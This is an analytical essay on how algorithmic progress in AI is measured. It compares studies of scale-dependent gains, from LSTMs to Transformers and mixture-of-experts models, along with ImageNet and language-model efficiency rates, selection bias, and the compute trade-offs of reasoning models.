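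Their formula puts the gain at about 1.5 at 10^17 FLOP, almost exactly 1 at 10^19, 1.2 at 10^20 and 18 at 10^24, so it is not a simple power of compute. Around 10^19 FLOP the two rules recommend nearly the same model, and a laboratory would have gained almost nothing from the correction. At much larger budgets, Kaplan's rule trains the model on too little text, and the waste grows roughly with the square root of compute. The calculation measures how much the correction helped a developer who had followed Kaplan's rule, but Gundlach and colleagues concede that for many models nobody knows which rule the developer used.

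### What the 3,360 consists of

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute, the total gain over LSTMs is a factor of 3,360. They attribute a factor of 352 to the move from LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule, 3.7 to the Chinchilla correction, and about 2.6 to changes whose gain they treat as constant across scales. Because these factors multiply, they measure each one's share of the total by its logarithm. The first two, which depend on scale, multiply to 1,309, or 88 per cent of the total on this measure. The move from LSTMs to Transformers alone accounts for 72 per cent.

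This leaves a factor of 6.5 between their total and the 22,000 of Ho and colleagues. Better data, better tokenizers, many small changes or an error in the extrapolated slopes could explain this gap. At a small scale of 10^16 FLOP, however, the same improvements might be worth only a factor of 20, while a decade of Moore's law would improve hardware by a factor of 32. A university group that trained small models throughout the period would have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

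If that is right, part of what looked like steady algorithmic discovery came from growing compute budgets. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, gives a simple example. Suppose Transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025, and nobody improves the algorithm in between. The usual method would still measure a tenfold gain over the seven years, or about 39 per cent a year. Most existing estimates cannot rule out this effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which infers software progress from models' benchmark scores, assumes the same rate of progress at 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP because there are too few data to test for a difference.

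### One series of models, two rates of progress

Gundlach and colleagues extend the argument with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers. In these models, parts of each layer consist of many separate small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters than it uses on any one token, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters on every token.

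Suppose a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts model every year with 4.1 times the previous year's compute, the growth rate for notable models, and never changes the method. Its gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year. (The rounded constants for the early-style Transformer give 59 per cent, or 42 per cent if the LSTM's budget grows instead.) Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2 over dense Transformers, so the growth rate measured against those is zero.

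Both rates are valid. The first describes how quickly LSTMs are falling behind, which matters for a history of the field, but no laboratory is deciding whether to train an LSTM. The 63 per cent doesn't show how much better next year's method will be than this year's, because it would continue for as long as budgets grew, even if all research on algorithms stopped. A rate of software progress therefore needs to be reported with the reference method and how compute changes over time.

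### Does the mixture-of-experts gain stay at two?

The zero depends entirely on the constant gain of 2, which Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier comparisons. Some of those were noisy, and some did not use equal compute on both sides. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, objects that later work found a larger gain that grows with compute, and cites two studies.

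The earlier of these, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024), reports more than 100 experiments with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters, varying the size of the experts and the amount of training text. It estimates that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this gain passes 40 times at about 10^25 FLOP. The gain grows slowly, doubling as compute rises by five orders of magnitude. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the gain grows by about 9 per cent a year.

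In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, to compare architectures at budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Their measure, "efficiency leverage", is the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model. It increased with compute in all the architectures they tested, and as the share of active experts fell. They predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a design with 3.1 per cent of experts active. For the same design, their formula gives about 4.6 at 10^20 FLOP if its logarithms use the bases that reproduce this prediction. The gain therefore rises by roughly a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, or about 15 per cent a year on the same growth path.

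They then tested the prediction by training Ling-mini-beta, which uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters on each token. It reached a slightly lower loss than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. This is good evidence for a gain of about 7 near that scale. It is weaker evidence that the gain grows with compute, because it is a single comparison and each model might have done better with a different amount of text.

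The studies' estimates of the gain differ by a factor of more than four at 10^20 FLOP, and their extrapolations rest on doubtful assumptions about the loss floor. Tian and colleagues fit a power law with no floor. Krajewski and colleagues fit a floor of 0.47, and their formula predicts a loss of 1.37 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, below every other estimate of the unpredictability of text given earlier. Losses on different text are not strictly comparable, but such a low prediction is a reason to trust their figures near 10^20 FLOP more than those near 10^25.

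Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks with size and that dense models would eventually outperform them. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this conflicting result to the experiment's design. Clark's group trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which was too little text for the larger models of both kinds, and mixture-of-experts models suffer more from such a shortage. Whether the gain grew or shrank with scale thus depended on how the amount of training data was set, a choice unrelated to the architecture. The theoretical paper *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) sets out when adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling formula rather than the exponents. Under those conditions, the gain would be close to constant across scales.

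The estimate of zero is probably wrong, and a rate of around 10 or 15 per cent a year against dense Transformers is more plausible. But this doesn't give us a single rate of progress. If the gain over dense models grows, the gain over LSTMs also grows faster, at something like 80 per cent a year or more instead of 63. The choice of reference method still changes the answer by a factor of about five.

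Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering which found that removing poor text helps at small compute budgets but helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

### Other measurements of the same step

Nobody has repeated the LSTM comparison at a larger scale, but several groups have estimated parts of it in other ways. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson and colleagues, 2025) separates improvements that help at every scale from those that need a lot of compute. In small experiments, the compute-dependent improvements made no difference or made the model slightly worse, while the others helped at all the scales tested. All the compute-dependent improvements in the paper change the attention mechanism, the part of a Transformer that draws on earlier tokens.

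According to Gundlach and colleagues, the Sanderson group put the gain from LSTMs to Transformers at 20 to 50 near 10^19 FLOP. Again, whether the fitted curves agree depends on which model has that budget. They give a gain of about 40, within the range, if the LSTM has 10^19 FLOP, and about 130, well above the range, if the Transformer does.

Ho and colleagues model the gain from the Transformer as a fixed multiplier, which they estimate at 7.2, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at about 77 at 2017 compute levels. They also cite a figure of 60 from Ho's group for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which is outside the interval Ho and colleagues give. A fixed multiplier fitted to models of many sizes averages over a gain that changes with size, so it need not match the gain at any particular size.

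The closest thing to a replication from 2026 is *pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September post by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author. They retrained models from seven open recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, using budgets of 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, changes to the models were worth a factor of 3.7 over the six years, and changes to the data a factor of 12. The factor of 3.7 supports the view that improvements to the Transformer itself have been modest at small scale. But the series starts with a Transformer, so it can't be used to check the LSTM's slope, and Patel leaves open whether the gains would be larger in bigger runs.

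Other evidence on slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol, who also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. They also cite several studies in which changing the architecture or optimiser barely affected the exponent.

### How far the lines can be trusted

The 3,360 figure comes from fitting lines to runs of 10^16 to about 10^17 FLOP and extending them to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest runs. Epoch AI points out that scale dependence might vary with scale, in which case extending a straight line would be wrong. The essay also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than algorithms whose benefits depend on scale.

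The fitted line for LSTMs is less certain than the one for Transformers. The modern Transformer's exponent of 0.093 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that another group measured with the same tokenizer on similar data. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so they could not check the LSTM exponent of 0.067 in the same way. They did try obvious alternatives. Adding a second layer made the LSTM worse at every size, while removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. But researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and nobody has made a comparable effort for LSTMs. Better design and training choices might have given LSTMs a steeper line and a smaller gap.

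The difference between the exponents is only about 0.02, and the total is very sensitive to it. Gundlach and colleagues changed this difference by 25 per cent in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. (Changing the exponent alone gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million, but that also moves the curve away from the losses they had measured, so it exaggerates the uncertainty.) The 25 per cent change is much larger than the statistical error on each exponent, which is at most 0.001. It allows for errors, such as poor tuning, that can be present even when the curve fits closely. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the logarithmic gain throughout, so their dominance is much more certain than the total.

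The total gain has changed between versions of the paper. In a summary of an earlier version, MIT FutureTech, the group behind the work, attributed 91 per cent of the gain at 2 × 10^23 FLOP to the two changes, and Epoch AI quoted a total of over 20,000. The total is now 3,360, partly because the current version uses a smaller compute budget. But the current constants would give less than 10,000 even at the larger budget, so the revised fit accounts for at least a factor of two.

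One well-tuned LSTM run on C4 at 10^19 FLOP would directly test the LSTM line two orders of magnitude beyond its present data. That compute budget is the largest in the Dwarkesh experiments but below frontier scale. At that budget, the LSTM line predicts a loss of about 4.0 and the early-style Transformer line about 3.4.

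## How the reference task changes the measured rate

The measured rate of progress depended heavily on whether the reference method was LSTMs or dense Transformers. The reference task matters too, but its effect is hard to isolate. Two groups measured progress in image recognition on the same test. One found that the compute needed halved every 16 months, and the other found that it halved every 9 months. For language models, published estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from a factor of about 1.6 to a factor of about 60.

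### One image test, two halving times

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) took AlexNet's score on ImageNet as a fixed target. AlexNet has the right label among its first five guesses for 79.1 per cent of the test images. Hernandez and Brown counted the training operations that newer networks needed to match this score, mostly by retraining them from public code. The best, EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations per pass. Over seven years, the compute needed therefore halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7 times a year.

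Small changes to the accuracy target and the training schedule changed the measured saving a lot. AlexNet had already reached 78.8 per cent after 62 of its 90 training passes. Stopping there would have lowered the target by only 0.3 percentage points, but the saving would have been a factor of 30 instead of 44. The original schedule cut the learning rate sharply after 30 passes, and many newer networks matched AlexNet on the 31st. Smoothing the schedule often raised the measured saving two- to fourfold, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. How soon a network reaches a low target depends on how fast it learns early in training, but developers had tuned most of these networks for final accuracy.

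Erdil and Besiroglu did not fix a target. They fitted their statistical model to published results at many levels of accuracy. In the model's compute term, each calendar year adds 0.159 and each unit of ln(compute) adds 0.154. A year of better methods is therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8, and the compute needed halves in

ln 2 × 0.154/0.159 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months

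Refitting the model to many resampled versions of the data gave a mean of 8.95 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months.

Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons for the gap between their figure and the earlier 16 months. One is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which makes algorithmic progress look slower. Their own estimates for different targets allow a check on this. (Accuracy here counts only the first guess, and the yearly gains follow from the halving times.)

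| Target accuracy | Halving time (months) | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

AlexNet's first guess is right about 63 per cent of the time. At that accuracy the halving time is still between 7 and 8 months, so the easy target explains almost none of the gap. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, the accuracy of the 2015 network ResNet-50. They found a tenfold saving in about four years and reported a halving time of 17 months, though the rounded figures give about 14. The target's difficulty makes a large difference only at the highest accuracies in the table, and 88 per cent is above Erdil and Besiroglu's estimated ceiling for 2012 methods.

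Their other reason is that modern software libraries run networks faster, including old networks retrained today. This is unlikely to explain much, because both groups mostly counted operations, and a faster library performs roughly the same operations in less time.

The groups also gathered their evidence differently. Hernandez and Brown trained nearly all the networks with similar settings and little tuning, and they list several reasons why 44 may be too low. Erdil and Besiroglu took each network as its developers had published it, usually with a size and settings chosen for high accuracy. The two estimates may not really disagree, since 16 months is well inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval.

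Changing the task itself made a bigger difference. For English-to-French translation, Hernandez and Brown estimate that the 2017 Transformer needed 61 times less training compute than a 2014 recurrent network to reach the same performance, which means the compute needed halved every six months. The methods compared also differ from those on ImageNet, so the difference in rate is not due to the task alone. They also report an eightfold reduction in a year for the board game Go and a fivefold reduction in two months for the video game Dota, each achieved by a single team.

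Even so, Hernandez and Brown used the ImageNet rate to estimate effective compute for AI as a whole. They multiplied a 25-fold efficiency gain on ImageNet up to 2018 by a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest training runs, and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. Many of those runs were for games or language, for which nobody had measured an efficiency gain over the whole period. They call this part of their paper speculative and think 25 is probably too low.

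### Published rates for language models

Ho and colleagues used prediction loss as their target. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they collected results for 231 models on passages from Wikipedia and on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Their statistical model treats progress as steady growth in the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of training text:

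N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates, a + b. The compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months by this estimate, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain each year, which others usually round to 3. The 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain comes from extending this rate over nine years, although no comparison in the data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

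Epoch AI gives an example that uses only MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher. Comparing it with the trend for earlier GPT models gives an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute. In terms of logarithmic growth rates,

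growth of horizon = s × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency)

where s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when compute rises by 1 per cent. To check that s is stable, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since the training methods barely change within a family. With s and the growth of compute known, the equation gives the growth of software efficiency, which they put at about 3.5 times a year. The time horizons of the Qwen models are themselves estimates from other benchmarks.

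Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher fitted a line to the training compute of the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median gain across levels was 16 times a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted more was close to 60 times a year. Scher's overall judgement was 20 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

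The 2026 retraining experiment on seven open recipes also used ten benchmarks, but these were easier than Scher's and mostly multiple choice. The experimenters paired the recipes with text collections from the same years. All the models had the same tokenizer and could read 2,048 tokens at a time. For each pairing, the experimenters looked for the best split of the compute budget between parameters and text, then compared the budgets that old and new versions needed to reach the same score. They could not compare the models by loss on their own training text, because the texts differed.

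Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain, which multiply to 44-fold, but the measured gain from replacing both was only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying separate gains also overstated the combined gain for the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

| Estimate | Target | Period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction loss | 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
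| Epoch AI | One benchmark (MMLU) | 2020–2025 | none given | 2 to 5 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon on software tasks | 2019–2025 | about 3.5 | 2 to 40 |
| Retraining experiment | Ten easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Scher | Index of ten benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 16 or about 60 | 2 to 200 |

The ranges for Ho's group and for Whitfill and colleagues are 95 per cent intervals listed by Epoch AI. The range for Ho's group is wider than in the original paper because it uses updated data. The narrow range for the retraining experiment leaves out much of the uncertainty about tuning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, has a main estimate of 6 a year, but its rates for individual pairs of models run from 2 to 400. This spread carries over into estimates of r, which use a yearly rate as an input.

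Estimates can also agree without measuring the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is Ho's estimate for the training compute needed to reach a fixed loss. The second is Dario Amodei's guess of about a fourfold gain per year. The third comes from the falling prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Training compute and the price of using a model need not fall together, so the third estimate gives the first little support.

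### Task, scale or period?

The rows of the table differ in almost everything, so the targets can't explain all of the differences in rate. Scher's median is about five times Ho's figure, but the two estimates cover periods that hardly overlap. Ho and colleagues left out improvements made after the main training run. Scher included them, scored reasoning models at their highest effort, and did not count the extra computation these models use to answer. Scher also kept models that may have learned from the outputs of larger ones. Each of Scher's choices could raise the measured rate even with the same test.

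The rates within Scher's data vary more than the published estimates do. Efficiency improved by a factor of about 2 a year at a score level of 50, and by a factor of about 30,000 a year at 45. Five points on the index seem unlikely to make that much difference. The line for level 50 is based on two models released within weeks of each other. The line for level 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute. Methods did not improve by that much in a week. Without Grok 3, the line is still steep, at about 3.5 orders of magnitude a year (a factor of about 3,000), so the problem is not limited to one model.

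Scale may explain most of the difference between Ho's figure and the retraining experiment's. GPT-4's training compute was about two million times the experiment's largest budget. The experimenters say that some recent improvements may matter only in larger models or on longer texts, and they did not test better tokenizers. They also chose one recipe and one text collection to represent each year, and different choices would have changed the result. They expect coding or problem-solving tests would have given very different figures and favoured different ways of preparing the training data.

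Two of their results give a better idea of what the task does by itself, because the models and budgets stay the same:

- At the largest budget, the newer NeoX recipe scored lower than GPT-2's on the ten benchmarks. It nonetheless had a lower loss on a collection of educational web pages, so which recipe counts as more efficient depends on the target. The experimenters warn that noise in the benchmark scores could also explain the reversal.
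- The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, program code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse on the benchmarks than OpenWebText, an older collection of web pages. The benchmarks mostly test ordinary English prose, for which code and patents are little help. On a programming test, the Pile would probably have come out ahead.

Even prediction loss can be measured in several ways, for example on short or long passages. Ho and colleagues note that Transformers may gain more over recurrent networks when the test passages are longer than about 1,000 tokens, because Transformers can make better use of distant text. Ho and colleagues did not control for passage length, so their estimate of 7.2 for the Transformer's gain averages over whatever lengths the original researchers used.

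Researchers could separate the effects of task and scale by scoring the same models on loss, general knowledge, mathematics and programming at each of several compute budgets. Differences in the gains between tests at one budget would be due to the task, while changes across budgets on one test would be due to scale. The retraining experiment already has most of what this needs, though models trained with 10^19 FLOP would score close to zero on many of the harder tests.

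### Old targets and new targets

Measurements against an old target tend to understate recent progress. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best reported error rate in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015, which left little room for better scores. Researchers can still measure how much compute a new network needs to reach AlexNet's accuracy, but an improvement that helps only with harder pictures, or with tasks other than labelling pictures, doesn't change that amount. Similarly, a method that let a model write long proofs but left its arithmetic unchanged would have a gain of exactly 1, meaning no improvement, on an arithmetic test.

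A fixed target also leaves out the advance that first made it reachable. AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points in 2012, and the factor of 44 includes none of that improvement because it starts from AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown think new abilities probably account for more progress than the savings they measured, perhaps a factor of 100 or more. For example, they suggest that DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. These are guesses, since nobody has scaled up the older programs to find out. When a jump is so large that the ratio means little, they recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute.

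Scher separates "catch-up" progress, which reduces the compute needed for an ability that some model already has, from progress at the frontier. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the result is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. It is also much easier to measure. But forecasts that use effective compute usually concern the frontier, so the catch-up rate may be the wrong input for them.

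New targets have the opposite bias. People tend to adopt a test because current models do interestingly well on it, so older models look worse on it than they would on an average task. Suppose a method gives a gain of 2 on a typical test and between 1 and 4 on about two-thirds of tests. If the logarithm of the gain follows a bell curve, the best of ten such tests will typically show a gain of nearly 6. A researcher who reported only that test would overstate the method's typical gain about threefold, even if the calculation was correct.

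Scher acknowledges this problem with the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to recent benchmarks and to tasks that require a model to use software tools. Hardly anyone trained models for such tasks two years earlier, and nobody could have prepared for a benchmark that did not yet exist. Scher replies that old tests, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, can be just as misleading because people now use AI for different things. That is a good reason to use recent tests when measuring how efficiently developers can reproduce today's abilities, but a weaker reason to treat the result as a general rate of progress.

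Researchers also choose methods by how well they do on the target. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites dropout and batch normalisation (a way of keeping the signals inside a network at a steady size), which the field adopted because they raised ImageNet scores. Some discarded methods might have helped more on other tasks. The choice of task can introduce a similar bias. Hernandez and Brown, for example, looked only at tasks that had received heavy investment and where everyone agreed progress had been large.

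Replacing the target whenever it becomes too easy does not solve the problem, because gains on different targets cannot be multiplied together. If the compute needed for a given score on reading tests falls tenfold in one year, and the compute needed for a given score on programming tests falls tenfold in the next, the product of 100 is not the efficiency gain on either task.

### Training towards the test

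Developers can also raise scores by training on material that resembles the test, and test questions sometimes end up in the training text by accident. If ten times the compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score, 5 extra points from practice on similar questions look like a 3.2-fold gain in efficiency, even if the model is no better at anything else. A reader of Scher's post objected that later models are more likely to benefit in both ways, and Scher agreed that this was an important limitation. Epoch AI thinks the effect should make people only slightly more sceptical of high rates, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

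Improving training data can overlap with training towards a test. Some recent text collections use a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model's performance. If developers measure that performance on multiple-choice questions, part of the twelvefold gain from data may be specific to such questions. Prediction loss is less exposed to deliberate training, but Ho and colleagues note that researchers may have adopted more favourable ways of calculating it over the years. They think the improvements in their data are too large for this to explain.

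### When better laboratories choose different budgets

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes a bias that a better choice of target would not remove. Ho and colleagues assume that all laboratories have equally good methods in any given year. In practice some have better methods than others, and they can learn this from small experiments before deciding how large a model to train. Whitfill shows the effect with a simplified formula in which loss depends only on the amount of training text, D:

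ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − β × ε

B is a constant, and ε is a laboratory's lead or lag relative to the average method of that year. The rate of progress is β_year/β, but ε does not appear in the data. If laboratories with better methods also use more text, the statistical fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the text, so β comes out too high and the rate of progress too low. If better methods let a laboratory use less text, β comes out too low and the rate too high. Both are plausible, since the firms with the most data often have the best engineers, but a firm that is already ahead has less reason to spend more.

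In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate was 45 per cent a year. The estimate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between text and methods was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much Whitfill assumes the laboratories differ. For a rough indication of the real bias, Whitfill compares values of β. Controlled experiments give about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04, which would make their growth rate around nine times too high. Since this factor applies to the logarithmic rate, a threefold gain per year would shrink to a gain of about 13 per cent. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate. Ho and colleagues instead attribute their low β to the scale of the models in their data.

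Scher's figures are open to the same criticism. The reader who raised the problem of training towards tests also argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, later models that matched them would make progress look faster than it was. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× a year, while the median stayed at 16×.

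Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm themselves. The retraining experiment comes close to this, since the experimenters set the budgets instead of developers choosing budgets to suit their own methods. Its low figure of 1.57 a year is therefore fairly safe from selection bias, but it applies only to small models on easy tests.

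## Reasoning models and what the older method could have reached

Most published rates of progress describe pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that none of the rates it collects fully captures later training, because too little is public about the compute it uses. This is a serious omission for reasoning models. OpenAI's o1, the first of them, came out in September 2024 and scored far higher on science and mathematics tests than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, although the extra training probably added less than 20 per cent to its training compute.

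It is hard to say how much compute the older method would have needed to match o1. Reasoning models are trained differently and also use more compute for each answer, so training compute is only part of the total. Researchers also disagree about whether the older models already had the ability but used it unreliably.

### A gain of about ten

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pre-training compute, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the estimated gain was about ninefold.

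They did the same for the hardest level of MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, and for a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition. They also tried other reasoning models from OpenAI, and compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. The gains lay between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

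The gain depended on the test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, it was four times higher on the mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. On about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, the gain was about 1, meaning that reasoning made essentially no difference. Reasoning brought little or no benefit on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning training helps most where a computer can check the answer. They admit that this pattern has exceptions, and that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks a computer can check, so an average across benchmarks probably overstates the benefit for ordinary work.

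No estimate was possible for several model families. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models for a reliable curve, Llama had no clear reasoning model, and Google's Gemini had no compute estimates. In addition, DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, was trained partly on the outputs of an earlier reasoning model, so it was not a clean example of the older method.

The S-shaped curve also limits which tests are usable, and the method works worst on those where reasoning models seem to have added the most. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4.5, and the old model scores 50 per cent. The gain is then about 5 for a reasoning model that scores 75 per cent, 90 for one that scores 95 per cent, and 390 for one that scores 98 per cent, so a three-point difference near the top of the scale roughly quadruples the result. When scores are near zero, the curve is too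 flat to extrapolate from, which is the same problem as with emergent abilities.

Ho and Berg think their figure could be too low, because the GPT models in the fit improved in method as well as in size. In the fit, all of that improvement is attributed to compute, so the older method appears to need less compute than it does. They also suggest that reasoning was plausibly a larger advance than the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks. This is true if the Transformer's gain was the fixed multiplier of 7.2 that Ho's earlier group estimated, but not if it was 77 or more, as Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated.

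### Counting the compute spent on answers

The compute-equivalent gain doesn't count the compute that reasoning models use to write out their long reasoning for each answer. In Epoch AI's test runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

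The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. An old-style model with 100 billion parameters uses 10^25 FLOP in training and writes 500 tokens per answer, while a reasoning model with the same size and training compute writes 15,000. To match the reasoning model's score, the old method would need ten times the training compute. If parameters and training text grow by the same factor, the larger model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so one answer takes about 3 × 10^15 FLOP from the reasoning model and 3.2 × 10^14 from the enlarged old-style model.

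| Answers over the model's lifetime | Old method, total FLOP | Reasoning model, total FLOP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 7.7 |
| 10 billion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 2.6 |
| 100 billion | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.4 |

The two methods break even at about 34 billion answers. A laboratory that wants a few thousand difficult proofs gets nearly the full tenfold saving. A company that answers routine questions for hundreds of millions of people might have done better with the larger old-style model, if it could have built one.

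Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could roughly separate the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold total gain would consist of two factors of about 3.2. The split is imprecise because the model also writes more when extended thinking is off.

The same problem affects estimates of yearly progress. A reader objected that reasoning training inflated the rates in *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Scher replied that a new training method is algorithmic progress, just as the Transformer was, but conceded that the comparison may be improper if the newer models make up for less training compute by using more compute when they answer.

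An older model can make the same trade. With the compute that the reasoning model uses for one answer of 15,000 tokens, the original model could write 30 answers of 500 tokens each, and a fairer comparison would let it do so.

### Giving the older model more attempts

Developers usually train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The model before this training is called the base model.

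Researchers test what RLVR adds by giving the base model k attempts at a problem and counting a success if any of them is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time will almost always look incapable if tested once, but it has a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

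In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on mathematics, programming and visual problems, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and up to 1,024 attempts. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The figures below are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems held out from its training.

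| RLVR steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, a similar base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RLVR-trained counterpart solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and does not give it new ones. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, raised the success rate at every number of attempts.

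Yue and colleagues have stronger evidence that RLVR leaves coverage roughly unchanged than that it narrows coverage. They compared models trained with six algorithms on the problems in the table, and three of those models solved slightly more within 256 attempts than the base model. On the easier MATH500 test, all six did so. They later reported the same overall pattern for Magistral Medium, a reasoning model they describe as near the frontier, but they limit their conclusion to current open-source methods.

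### Lucky guesses and the missing checker

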